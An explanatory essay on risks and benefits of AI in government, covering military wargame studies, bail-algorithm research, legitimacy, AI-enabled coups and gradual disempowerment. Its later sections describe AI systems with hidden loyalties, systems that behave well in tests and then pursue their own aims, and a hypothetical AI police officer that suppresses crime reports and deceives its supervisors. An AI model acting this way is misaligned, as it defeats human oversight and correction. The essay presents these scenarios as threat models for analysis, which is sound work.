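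The models also responded strangely to instructions. GPT-3.5 recommended firing at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's orders, which were to protect American lives first, then limit damage to the ships, and then avoid escalation. It made no significant difference whether Lamparth and colleagues described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. When the models wrote out the teams' discussions, the players hardly disagreed, so such a discussion would be little help to a leader who wants advisers to challenge a bad plan. Lamparth and colleagues urge policymakers to be cautious about giving such systems autonomy or following their strategic advice.

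Other experiments used only models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), most of the models tested escalated even when the scenario began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Models differ greatly in how much they escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

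Payne, a professor at King's College London, ran a more elaborate simulation in which newer models led two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced a move of its own and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to imitate accidents.

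| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so in one game. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of simulated accidents, though it had already chosen extreme actions. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

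Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all those with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he can't fully separate the two effects. But he concludes that a model which looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another, and that safety tests should vary the time pressure.

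### Do simulated crises predict real behaviour?

There are good reasons to doubt that a model advising a real government would behave as it did in Payne's games. His scenarios pressed the players to escalate. In some, backing down could cost a country its allies, and in one, the rising power's opportunity might not come again. The models also played leaders with set personalities, including one described as unpredictable. Language models learn from large amounts of text, so they may have written what such a character would do in a story about a nuclear crisis. A deployed system would more likely summarise intelligence or suggest options to officials who could reject them.

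Payne's games also had no human players to compare the models with. Human specialists with the same instructions might have used nuclear weapons often too, because they would know nobody would die. Lamparth and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people and models the same game, but they tested older models and only one scenario.

The results are therefore poor evidence of how likely an AI system is to start a war. They give more reason to doubt that a language model will be cautious by default or will interpret an instruction as its user meant it. If simulations don't predict real behaviour, a model's restraint in one gives little reassurance either.

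### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In 2026 a dispute over the limits of military AI reached the American courts. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was negotiating a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. President Trump then told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage.

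Anthropic argues that AI models are not reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates people's rights, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). The Pentagon says private companies should not be able to constrain military action. The Justice Department adds that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the military unsure how it can use Claude and might disable systems during an operation.

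On weapons, Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's objection is that the technology isn't good enough, so better models could weaken it. The Pentagon's objection is about who decides, so an official could agree that Claude isn't fit to control a weapon and still think that an elected government, not a supplier, should make that judgement. The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses doesn't prove that it planned to build such a weapon, since US policy already calls for human oversight of the use of force.

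Anthropic and the Pentagon both accepted some use of AI in war. Claude was already part of the military's systems, and The Week reports that the Pentagon kept using it to support the bombing of Iran during the dispute. Several of the officers in Lushenko's survey also objected to weapons without human oversight, so the disagreement wasn't simply between a technology company and soldiers.

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation, and on 27 August she blocked it permanently. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a fair chance to respond. She also rejected the claim that Anthropic kept secret access to models in national security systems. But she wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, so her ruling doesn't require the department to accept Anthropic's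 limits. The ruling also doesn't decide whether autonomous weapons are acceptable.

Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars. This makes it less likely that the company took its position for short-term profit, though a reputation for caution may attract customers. As of late August, a separate, narrower case was still pending in a federal appeals court in Washington, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). The Daily Record reports that this case concerns another designation, which could exclude Anthropic from civilian government contracts.

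## Why do some experts think the benefits outweigh the risks?

Most experts who favour AI in government argue that officials make errors too, and that a fair assessment has to compare AI's errors with theirs. The best-known evidence for their view comes from American bail hearings, where researchers could check an algorithm's predictions and judges' decisions against what defendants later did.

### Comparing AI with real officials

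Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that government already runs on human algorithms, meaning the thought processes of officials and the procedures of legislatures, agencies and courts. These have the same faults that critics find in machine learning, which they call complex, opaque and prone to bias. Officials forget things, get tired and hold racial prejudices, and committees slip into groupthink. In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for a federal body that advises American agencies on procedure, Coglianese describes the choice as "digital algorithms versus human algorithms". On this view, an agency that rejects software because its decisions can't be fully explained should ask whether its staff can fully explain their own decisions.

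The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also points to the problem of noise. Noise is unwanted variation, as when two judges reach different results in the same case, whereas bias pushes decisions in one direction. The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023) summarises his view that such variation turns the law into something like a lottery. A claimant turned down by a strict official cannot know that a colleague would have approved the claim. A fixed statistical model gives the same answer to the same facts, although a chatbot may not.

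Research on judges supports the complaint. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges even though the courts assigned cases at random. Judges also tend to use less information than they claim to. In one bail experiment, a rule with only two factors best described how about three quarters of the participants decided.

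Some of this variation reflects values, however. A lenient judge accepts more missed court dates to avoid jailing people who would have come back, and a strict judge does the opposite. Software can't settle which judge is right. It applies the same trade-off to everyone, and someone has to choose that trade-off when setting the risk score above which a person stays in jail.

Coglianese and Lai want agencies to decide case by case whether to use machine learning. According to Coglianese, it needs a repeated task, a well-defined objective and a large amount of data. He sees no general bar to it in American law, so his argument can extend to automatic decisions about benefits or permits. The argument is much weaker for policy, where people disagree about the objective and few decisions repeat. Coglianese suggests that software could help choose the "best" of several possible rules, but people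 would still have to write the rules and define "best."

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, consider this line of argument far too optimistic for decisions about people. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, accepts most of Sunstein's theory but warns that it needs empirical and technical qualifications. The bail research shows why those qualifications matter.

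### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They chose bail because the law treats the bail decision as a prediction. New York judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, not guilt or deserved punishment, so the study uses "crime" to mean a missed court date in its main New York results.

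The researchers trained a model on some of the cases and tested it on others. The model combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. Its inputs included current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. If judges jailed people for good reasons that the records don't show, such as a threat made in court, those people may have been riskier than they appear from the records. A model that released them could then seem safer than it was.

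Kleinberg and colleagues first avoided this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges. Cases went to judges more or less at random, so both groups saw similar defendants. A strict judge who ranked people well would jail everyone a lenient judge jails, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judge releases. The researchers could check this because they knew how the released defendants had behaved. Stricter judges picked their additional detainees from across the range of risk. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, they jailed 13 more of every 100 defendants and reduced crime by 18.7%. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction with about half as many extra detentions.

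To estimate the effect of replacing all the judges' decisions, the researchers also had to estimate what would have happened if some jailed defendants had been released. They assigned each of these defendants the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. They then repeated the calculation assuming that the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested, and the gains remained even under fairly extreme versions of this assumption.

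In the published version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated the gain at up to 24.7% less crime with the same number of people in jail, or up to 41.9% fewer people in jail with no increase in crime. The table applies these figures to 1,000 typical defendants from the study.

| Who decides | Held in jail | Released and miss a court date |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 112 |
| Algorithm, with as many people in jail | 264 | 84 |
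| Algorithm, with as many missed court dates | 153 | 112 |

The algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The 2017 version reports smaller gains in a national data set of about 150,000 felony defendants, with 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people in jail.

The study also suggests why judges did worse. They released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear. Sunstein (2023), in *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, blames "Current Offense Bias", the habit of giving too much weight to the latest charge. A person with a long record of missed hearings may go free because the new charge is minor. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate the judges, and it outperformed them too. It had learned the judges' general habits but not their variation from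 case to case, which suggests that much of that variation was noise.

These gains were only simulated. The researchers wrote that their figures were "not meant to suggest a policy in which algorithms actually make these decisions", because courts would use such a tool as an aid and judges might not follow it. They also warned against extending the result to sentencing, where retribution, deterrence and remorse matter as well as risk. So the study supports giving judges a prediction to consider, and the researchers don't argue for more than that.

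### What happened when judges got risk scores

Many American courts already give judges a risk score and let them overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first to do so. The paper estimated how much misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) would have followed if each judge had released the same number of people strictly by score. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance.

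The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They appear to have used relevant facts that the score left out, and in a survey they gave more weight than other judges to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. They were also less likely to become stricter after a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Banning overrides would improve the average decision in this city, but it would also stop the best judges from improving on the algorithm.

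Virginia tried risk scores in sentencing, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response but often departed from the recommendations. They detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In a simulation, always following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for young people. A judge who overrules the score because a defendant is 19 may have predicted the risk correctly but have a different aim, such as giving young people another chance.

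The first randomised trial on this question, in Dane County, Wisconsin, is harder for supporters of automation to explain. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) showed a judge the recommendation of a widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in a random selection of cases. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it slightly more often, in about 76% of cases instead of 70%, but did not make the decisions more accurate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble if released without it.

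The Wisconsin result may differ from the findings in New York and the mid-Atlantic city partly because the studies used different cut-offs. In Wisconsin, the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of the 1,891 cases and the judge imposed it in only 25%, so a harsh cut-off counted against the tool even if it ranked people well. The other two studies removed that effect by comparing judges and algorithms at the same release rate. The Wisconsin tool, the Public Safety Assessment, is also much simpler than the New York model, since it just adds up nine factors. And the Wisconsin trial followed only one judge, who may have been unusually good.

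Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that risk tools have had at most modest effects on real decisions about bail and sentencing. They found only one advanced machine-learning system in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most courts use older formulas with limited accuracy. Given one defendant who later got into trouble and one who didn't, a typical pretrial tool would score the first higher about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The large gains in New York therefore come from a kind of system that courts have hardly tried.

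### Correcting every case at once

A second argument for AI is that people can test and repair it more easily than they can change a workforce. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the economists behind the bail study, made this argument in a 2019 New York Times article, "Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People". He and a colleague had once sent out thousands of invented CVs to show that employers discriminated by race. When he and other colleagues later found racial bias in a hospital algorithm, they could study its data directly and build a less biased version.

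An agency can test a model on last year's cases before using it on anyone, compare its errors for different groups, then change it and test it again. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, engineers can remove links to race or sex from the data, add a fairness requirement while the model learns, or adjust its results afterwards. The agency can then start using the corrected model for all new cases on the same day. An agency with a thousand biased caseworkers would have to retrain each of them and could not be sure the training had worked.

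Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination through their inputs or what they are designed to predict, but thinks well-built ones hold great promise for removing it. Algorithms can even reveal biases that nobody had named before, as he thinks happened with the bail judges. Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025) similarly argues that an algorithm has to specify the reasons for a decision, which can expose bias in the human decisions it learned from.

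This argument has a mathematical limit. Suppose that 50 out of 100 defendants in one group would miss court if released, compared with 20 out of 100 in another. In both groups, a tool catches 80% of the people who would miss court and wrongly flags 20% of those who wouldn't. In the first group it flags 40 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so 80% of its flags are right. In the second it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so only half are right. The tool's error rates are the same for both groups, but its flags are less reliable in the second. No adjustment can make both measures equal while the groups differ, unless the tool makes no errors, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. Supporters can reply that officials face the same conflict without seeing the numbers.

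Testing also depends on good records. If police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods, a tool that predicts arrests may pass every test and still be wrong about who commits crimes. A mistake in an update reaches everyone as quickly as a correction does.

In principle, this argument applies at every level of delegation. It is strongest for a fixed model that handles many similar cases, even if its decisions take effect automatically. It is weaker for an AI agent that chooses its own steps, because past cases can't cover everything the agent might do, and weaker still if the vendor can change the model without telling the agency.

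### Better access to services and lawmaking

Supporters also expect AI to help people who now wait a long time for an answer. In *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, a commentary for the libertarian Reason Foundation, Sill (2026) argues that AI can speed up well-defined routine work and leave staff more time for complex cases and direct service. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on delays in the American food-benefit programme, suggests that AI could shorten each contact with the office or let people complete more of the process themselves. Delay does serious harm when someone needs money for food, so a slightly less accurate system that answers at once could sometimes serve people better than an office that is hard to reach.

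Bruce Schneier, who warned the House of Representatives about AI and combined government databases, also sees democratic uses for the technology. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that it can strengthen individual legislators, judges and citizens. A legislator with a small staff often depends on lobbyists to draft technical parts of a bill. They suggest that a trustworthy AI tool that the legislator controls might be a better source of help. They report that by the end of 2024 about 20% of staff in American state legislatures were using AI and another 40% were considering it.

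Some experts also describe tools for hearing from more citizens. The European organisation Make.org runs large online consultations, the Scottish Parliament is funding software for public deliberation, and the Japanese legislator Takahiro Anno and his party have built applications for talking with voters. AI can also give judges a second opinion. Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, has used it to check the ordinary meaning of words in a statute.

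Schneier and Sanders's examples show that people are using these tools, but not that citizens gained influence as a result. A legislature could use AI to summarise a million comments and then ignore the summary. Schneier and Sanders recognise that the technology can serve either side. They criticise an American programme that pays vendors to use AI to reject requests for medical treatment that the government considers wasteful, and say the same technology could speed up approvals.

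They support a role for AI in government only if it spreads power and does not automate the decisions of a central authority. They don't object to independent judges choosing their own tools, but would worry if one company's product came to dominate the courts. Their argument therefore supports using AI for advice and drafting, at the bottom of the scale, and counts against giving it autonomous authority, at the top.

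### AI judges and software representatives

A few scholars go further and ask whether AI could hold a public role itself. A 2017 post on Oxford Law Blogs used the phrase "adjudicating by algorithm" for a future in which algorithms decide individual cases at government agencies. In a 2019 article, "Chief Justice Robots", the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that we should evaluate an AI judge by the opinions it writes, not by how it produces them. If expert readers found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges, he saw no good reason to refuse it the job.

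An advantage of Volokh's test is that researchers could run it, using readers who don't know which opinions a machine wrote. But a persuasive opinion may still be wrong, and language models are especially good at writing plausible text. His proposal also depends on future technology. When Ben-Michael and colleagues compared a language model with the Wisconsin judge in 2024, the model made worse bail decisions. Newer models might do better, but the result is a reason to test a model's decisions as well as its prose.

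A more modest version of the idea, letting algorithms make decisions such as whether to grant bail, has some appeal for people who distrust the courts. Conversable Economist would rather have an algorithm decide bail for a loved one than an unknown judge. Most people seem to prefer human decision-makers. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) treats this preference, which persists even where algorithms generally perform better, as a puzzle for law and policy. But a person may also prefer a human judge because a human can listen and be held responsible.

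In a 2018 TED talk, César Hidalgo, a physicist who then led a research group at MIT, proposed giving each citizen a software agent that would learn the person's views and vote on bills for them. Nobody has time to study hundreds of laws, which makes direct democracy difficult, and a personal agent might solve that problem. It could also vote on each issue separately, whereas a voter who agrees with a party on taxes may now have to accept its policy on schools.

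How much authority AI would have under Hidalgo's proposal depends on whether citizens approve each vote their AI agents cast. If they do, the agents only recommend, but if millions of agents vote without asking, software makes law, which is close to the most authority AI could have. An agent would also have to predict its owner's views on questions the owner has never considered. Many people form such views by listening to others and sometimes change their minds, and a prediction from past opinions would miss that. No country has replaced its legislators in this way, so there are no real-world results to judge it by. Of the supporters discussed here, Hidalgo comes closest to giving AI authority over policy, but he still wants it to follow the wishes of individual citizens.

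### Measured results in public offices

Several British trials tested AI assistants that draft documents, summarise meetings or write computer code. More than 20,000 officials took part in the largest, and staff reported saving 26 minutes a day, according to Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report*. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) covers a longer trial at the Department for Work and Pensions, and *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) covers one with programmers.

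| Trial | People taking part | Average time saved per day |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant across government | Over 20,000 | 26 minutes |
| Office assistant at the Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | 19 minutes |
| Coding assistants in 50 departments and agencies | Over 1,000 | 56 minutes |

At the Department for Work and Pensions, 73% of participants also said that the quality of their work had improved. People aren't very good at estimating how long a task would have taken without a new tool, and those who enjoy using one may overrate it. The department's trial focused on staff in central offices rather than those who deal with claimants.

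Evidence on casework is more limited but more relevant. *Due Process on Hold* cites a randomised trial in which chatbots, when accurate, helped caseworkers answer factual questions. The Social Security Administration's pilot, which Ho described to the Senate, recorded faster handling of appeals and fewer returned cases.

The most impressive result comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams have only minutes for each report and can't visit every family. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of being placed in foster care within two years. They were free to ignore the score.

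Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams didn't do more investigations overall, so the improvement came from choosing different families. Hospital records make the result more convincing because social workers don't decide who is admitted with an injury.

The effects on fairness were encouraging but less certain. Differences in harm between groups of children roughly halved, but this change was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Teams without the score investigated low-risk Black children at unusually high rates, and teams with it investigated fewer of them. Only about 4% of the children in the study were Black, so Grimon and Mills advise caution about that finding.

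The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed, such as who was now living in the home. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) suggested that algorithms often disappoint because agencies don't use them to draw on what people do best. This tool did draw on those strengths, which may explain why it succeeded and the Wisconsin risk score made no difference.

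Grimon and Mills estimate that the social workers with the algorithm did better on both safety and fairness than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to estimate this from the data because law and practice ruled out letting the algorithm make the decisions for a group of families.

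## Why do other experts see danger even in accurate systems?

The bail and child-protection studies evaluated algorithms by their results, such as missed court dates and hospital admissions. Some experts think a system could do well on every such measure and still be dangerous to put in authority. One argument is that a government owes people reasons for its decisions and a say in them, however good those decisions are. Other arguments concern who would control an accurate system, how a state would treat citizens it no longer needed, and whether a system that did well in tests would still behave well once it had power.

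### Reasons and a say

Suppose a tax office uses a model to choose whom to audit, and the model is nearly always right. A shopkeeper chosen for an audit asks why it picked her. The office replies that the model finds people who are likely to have evaded tax, and that nobody can explain its choice in more detail. Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that this kind of answer isn't good enough, even if the shopkeeper did evade tax.

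Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which computer algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part. Officials may still sign the decisions. He sets aside privacy and focuses on opacity, meaning that people can't understand how the system reaches its results.

Danaher's argument rests on legitimacy, which a public body must have before it can rightly force its decisions on people. Some philosophers judge a procedure by its results, and others by how it treats the people it affects. Danaher thinks both matter. If only results counted, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this led to more accurate verdicts. But nobody could object to a respectful process that plainly led to bad decisions if treatment were all that counted.

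He models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund, who asked what would follow if we judged governments by results. Some people are better than others at working out which decisions will turn out well, so it seems that they should rule. Estlund rejects this conclusion because a government must be able to justify its procedures with reasons that the people living under them can understand. Danaher applies the same test to algorithms, and his argument has two premises:

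1. A legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves people less room to do either.

Danaher concludes that growing reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. Neither of his premises is about accuracy. If anything, accuracy adds to the danger, because good results persuade governments to rely on a system. His example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each item to any shelf with free space. This reduces waste and moves stock faster, and the workers know what the system is for, but they can't find anything unless the algorithm plots their route. He fears that public administration could gradually become like this as governments adopt one useful system after another.

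The second premise is easier to attack than the first, because an agency can choose a system that people understand. New Zealand did so with its missed-deadline rule. Danaher accepts that this is possible but expects it to be very hard in practice. Companies and agencies have reasons to keep their systems secret, as Idaho did with its care budgets. Machine-learning systems also form their own rules, and programmers build new systems on top of old ones, so someone who understands one part may be unable to explain the result.

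Danaher also doubts that human review solves the problem. Since 1995 European law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. But a reviewer can't assess reasoning that no human can follow. If only specialists can follow it, the shopkeeper and the courts have to take their word for it, which replaces rule by algorithm with rule by experts. Danaher grants that people already defer to experts in much of public life, but he sees this as a compromise we should improve on if we can. A personal AI assistant that explained the tax office's model to the shopkeeper wouldn't help much either, because she would then depend on a second system that she couldn't check.

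A later reply, *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads rulers to violate the public's rights or their own duties to the public. A secretive minister, for example, may deny voters the information they need to hold him to account. An algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties, so the paper concludes that standards designed for human rulers apply less strongly to it, and that critics need a new basis for calling its rule illegitimate.

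One possible answer is that the duties stay with the people who use the system, which is close to the Albanian court's reasoning about Diella. If the tax office had to give the shopkeeper reasons before it bought the model, it still has to afterwards. This answer works well when an identifiable official made the decision, but less well under autonomous authority, where the official responsible may never have seen the case.

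Danaher doesn't want governments to dismantle these systems. He thinks they could improve tax collection and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still want the tax office to use its model. He identifies a drawback that accuracy doesn't remove, but people who care mostly about results will give it little weight.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

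Danaher's argument applies even to a government that means well, while another argument concerns leaders who want to take or keep power illegally. These leaders need people to arrest opponents and guard ministries, and those people can refuse. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials, which could let a very small group seize control without anyone else's support.

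They describe three ways a coup could happen. A political or military leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that pass inspection and that the army then uses. Or a few insiders could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and planning. In each case the AI does exactly what the person controlling it wants, so a more reliable system makes the coup more likely to succeed. Such a coup is a form of power concentration, which the Delphi panel rated among the most severe risks.

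Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why the human check works even in dictatorships. A government that badly harms its soldiers' families risks a revolt, or soldiers standing aside while others overthrow it. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken this check, and might let a state stop protests before they had any effect.

Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal suggest that officials seldom refuse orders, so a sceptic could reply that AI would replace a safeguard that barely works. But joining a coup is a much more serious decision than helping to run a welfare scheme. An official who sends out a debt notice can assume that somebody has checked the law, while soldiers and officials in a coup know that they are choosing a side. If enough of them hesitate, the coup can fail.

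A more hopeful objection is that developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Such a system might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript, and a government that used it would then be harder to overthrow. However, someone has to decide which orders the system should refuse, and other people need a way to check that it would. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how controversial it is for a company to set these limits. A parliament could set them instead, but it would still need inspectors who could find a loyalty that someone had deliberately hidden in the system.

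The plotters would also be taking a risk. Once they had dismissed the people who could supervise the AI systems, nobody could stop those systems if they turned out to have aims of their own.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with gradual disempowerment, a slower process that needs no plotters. They argue that governments serve people partly because of formal control, such as elections, and partly because states depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, so they have reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. They think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that we overlook it because no state has ever been without it.

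| What the state needs | How this gives people influence | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | The state gains when its people are educated and productive | Much of the revenue could come from the profits of AI |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders or let a government fall | Surveillance and fighting could need far fewer people |
| Lawmakers, judges and officials | They use discretion, and others can question them | AI could write and interpret laws too complex for people to follow |

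Competition would then push people out of these roles. A state that kept people in charge of its defence or economic planning might fall behind a rival that didn't. AI administrators would also cost less over time, and would not take bribes or challenge their superiors. At first, crime might fall and public services might improve. People would still vote, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and even on what existing laws meant. A government could then ignore voters with few consequences for itself. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people would be unable to meet their basic needs even though the economy was very rich.

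They expect people to find this hard to stop, because losing influence in one area leads people to lose it in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers.

The nearest real example is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from oil or another resource and so has less need to bargain with taxpayers. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly prosperous. They suggest a different worry, that a state can keep its citizens comfortable without giving them much say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from taxing wages. But Norway still needs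 its people to staff the army, the courts and most of the economy, whereas Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state that doesn't.

The Marginal Revolution blog post *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) calls the argument one of the smarter ones of its kind but questions whether humans were ever in control. It argues that a society could overpower any one person by uniting against them, but that this rarely happens because people don't collude that well. The post says there is no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude either, and predicts that many people will own AI and that checks and balances will continue.

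The point about collusion doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, who say the process needs no coordination between AI systems. Rival ministries and companies could each replace people just to save money. The point about ownership is stronger, because people who own AI would still have an income, and governments would still have a reason to listen to them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes labelled very rough, develops this second point. It accepts that states may neglect citizens whose work they don't need, but argues that the profits from AI have to go to someone and that the owners will by default be human. Humans would therefore keep power, but it would pass to a fairly small group of business owners and officials. The heads of the leading states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and these leaders would be few enough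 to reach an agreement. The notes include a guess that, if developers solve misalignment, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than a few people ending up with nearly all of it.

These outcomes may differ little for a person who depends on a benefits office, but they call for different remedies. If the main danger is a small group of owners, spreading ownership and taxing profits would help even if machines did all the work. If people lose influence because nobody needs their work, governments might have to keep people in some roles even where AI performs better.

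The notes also say that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily bad. People are selfish and often incompetent, so if AI systems really did serve human interests, refusing to hand over control could be "a grave mistake". Danaher would answer that good decisions don't make up for people having no part in making them, so measuring the systems' performance could not settle the disagreement.

Another objection is that a slow process gives people time to see the problem and respond. This is plausible in the early stages, but a later response might depend on skills and influence that people had already lost. Wuttke and colleagues fear that this loss will happen within individual agencies.

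Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues leave resistance out of their scenario and treat people as onlookers, although people have often organised revolts in periods of disruptive technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters recently went on strike partly over the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States and China's government keeps tighter control of its economy. This makes it less likely that people everywhere will lose power in the same way.

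He admits that the direct impact of the early revolts was often short-lived. Strikes also work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Jedlička doesn't predict a safe outcome either. He thinks people who depend on AI for their living could come into serious conflict with people who lose theirs to it, perhaps before the technology is as powerful as either side expects.

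### Systems that behave well until they have authority

All of this could happen with AI systems that do what their users want. Misalignment is a further danger, because a misaligned system can look reliable while people can still correct it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* summarises a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Developers train AI systems by selecting the ones that appear to do a task well. A system with different aims may also do the task well, because this is the best way to stay in use and gain control of resources. It continues to behave while conditions are stable, but it may begin to pursue its real aims if something unusual happens, especially something that makes the system harder to control. Many systems might do so at the same time.

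This weakens the argument that agencies can test a model on old cases before they use it. The test is informative if the model behaves the same way when it has authority. A fixed formula does, but a capable system might be able to tell a test from real use and behave differently. Agencies also cannot fully test how a system would behave with authority over a ministry without giving it that authority.

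The obvious objection is that this is speculative and hard to disprove, because a harmless system and a deceptive one would give the same answers in a test. Experts also disagree about whether AI systems can have aims. But a simpler version of the problem doesn't depend on hidden aims. The same blog post describes a robot police officer ordered to reduce the crime rate. It makes crimes as difficult as possible to report, so it appears to be doing an excellent job by the official figures, and then deceives its supervisors so that they don't correct it.

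Both versions appeared in a 2021 survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, which the post describes. They asked people working in AI safety and governance how likely five routes to catastrophe were: a sudden superintelligence, systems that seek influence, systems that optimise the wrong measure, a war caused by AI, and deliberate misuse. Respondents gave these roughly equal probabilities and gave a higher one to the catch-all option, "something else". Their median estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe was about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%.

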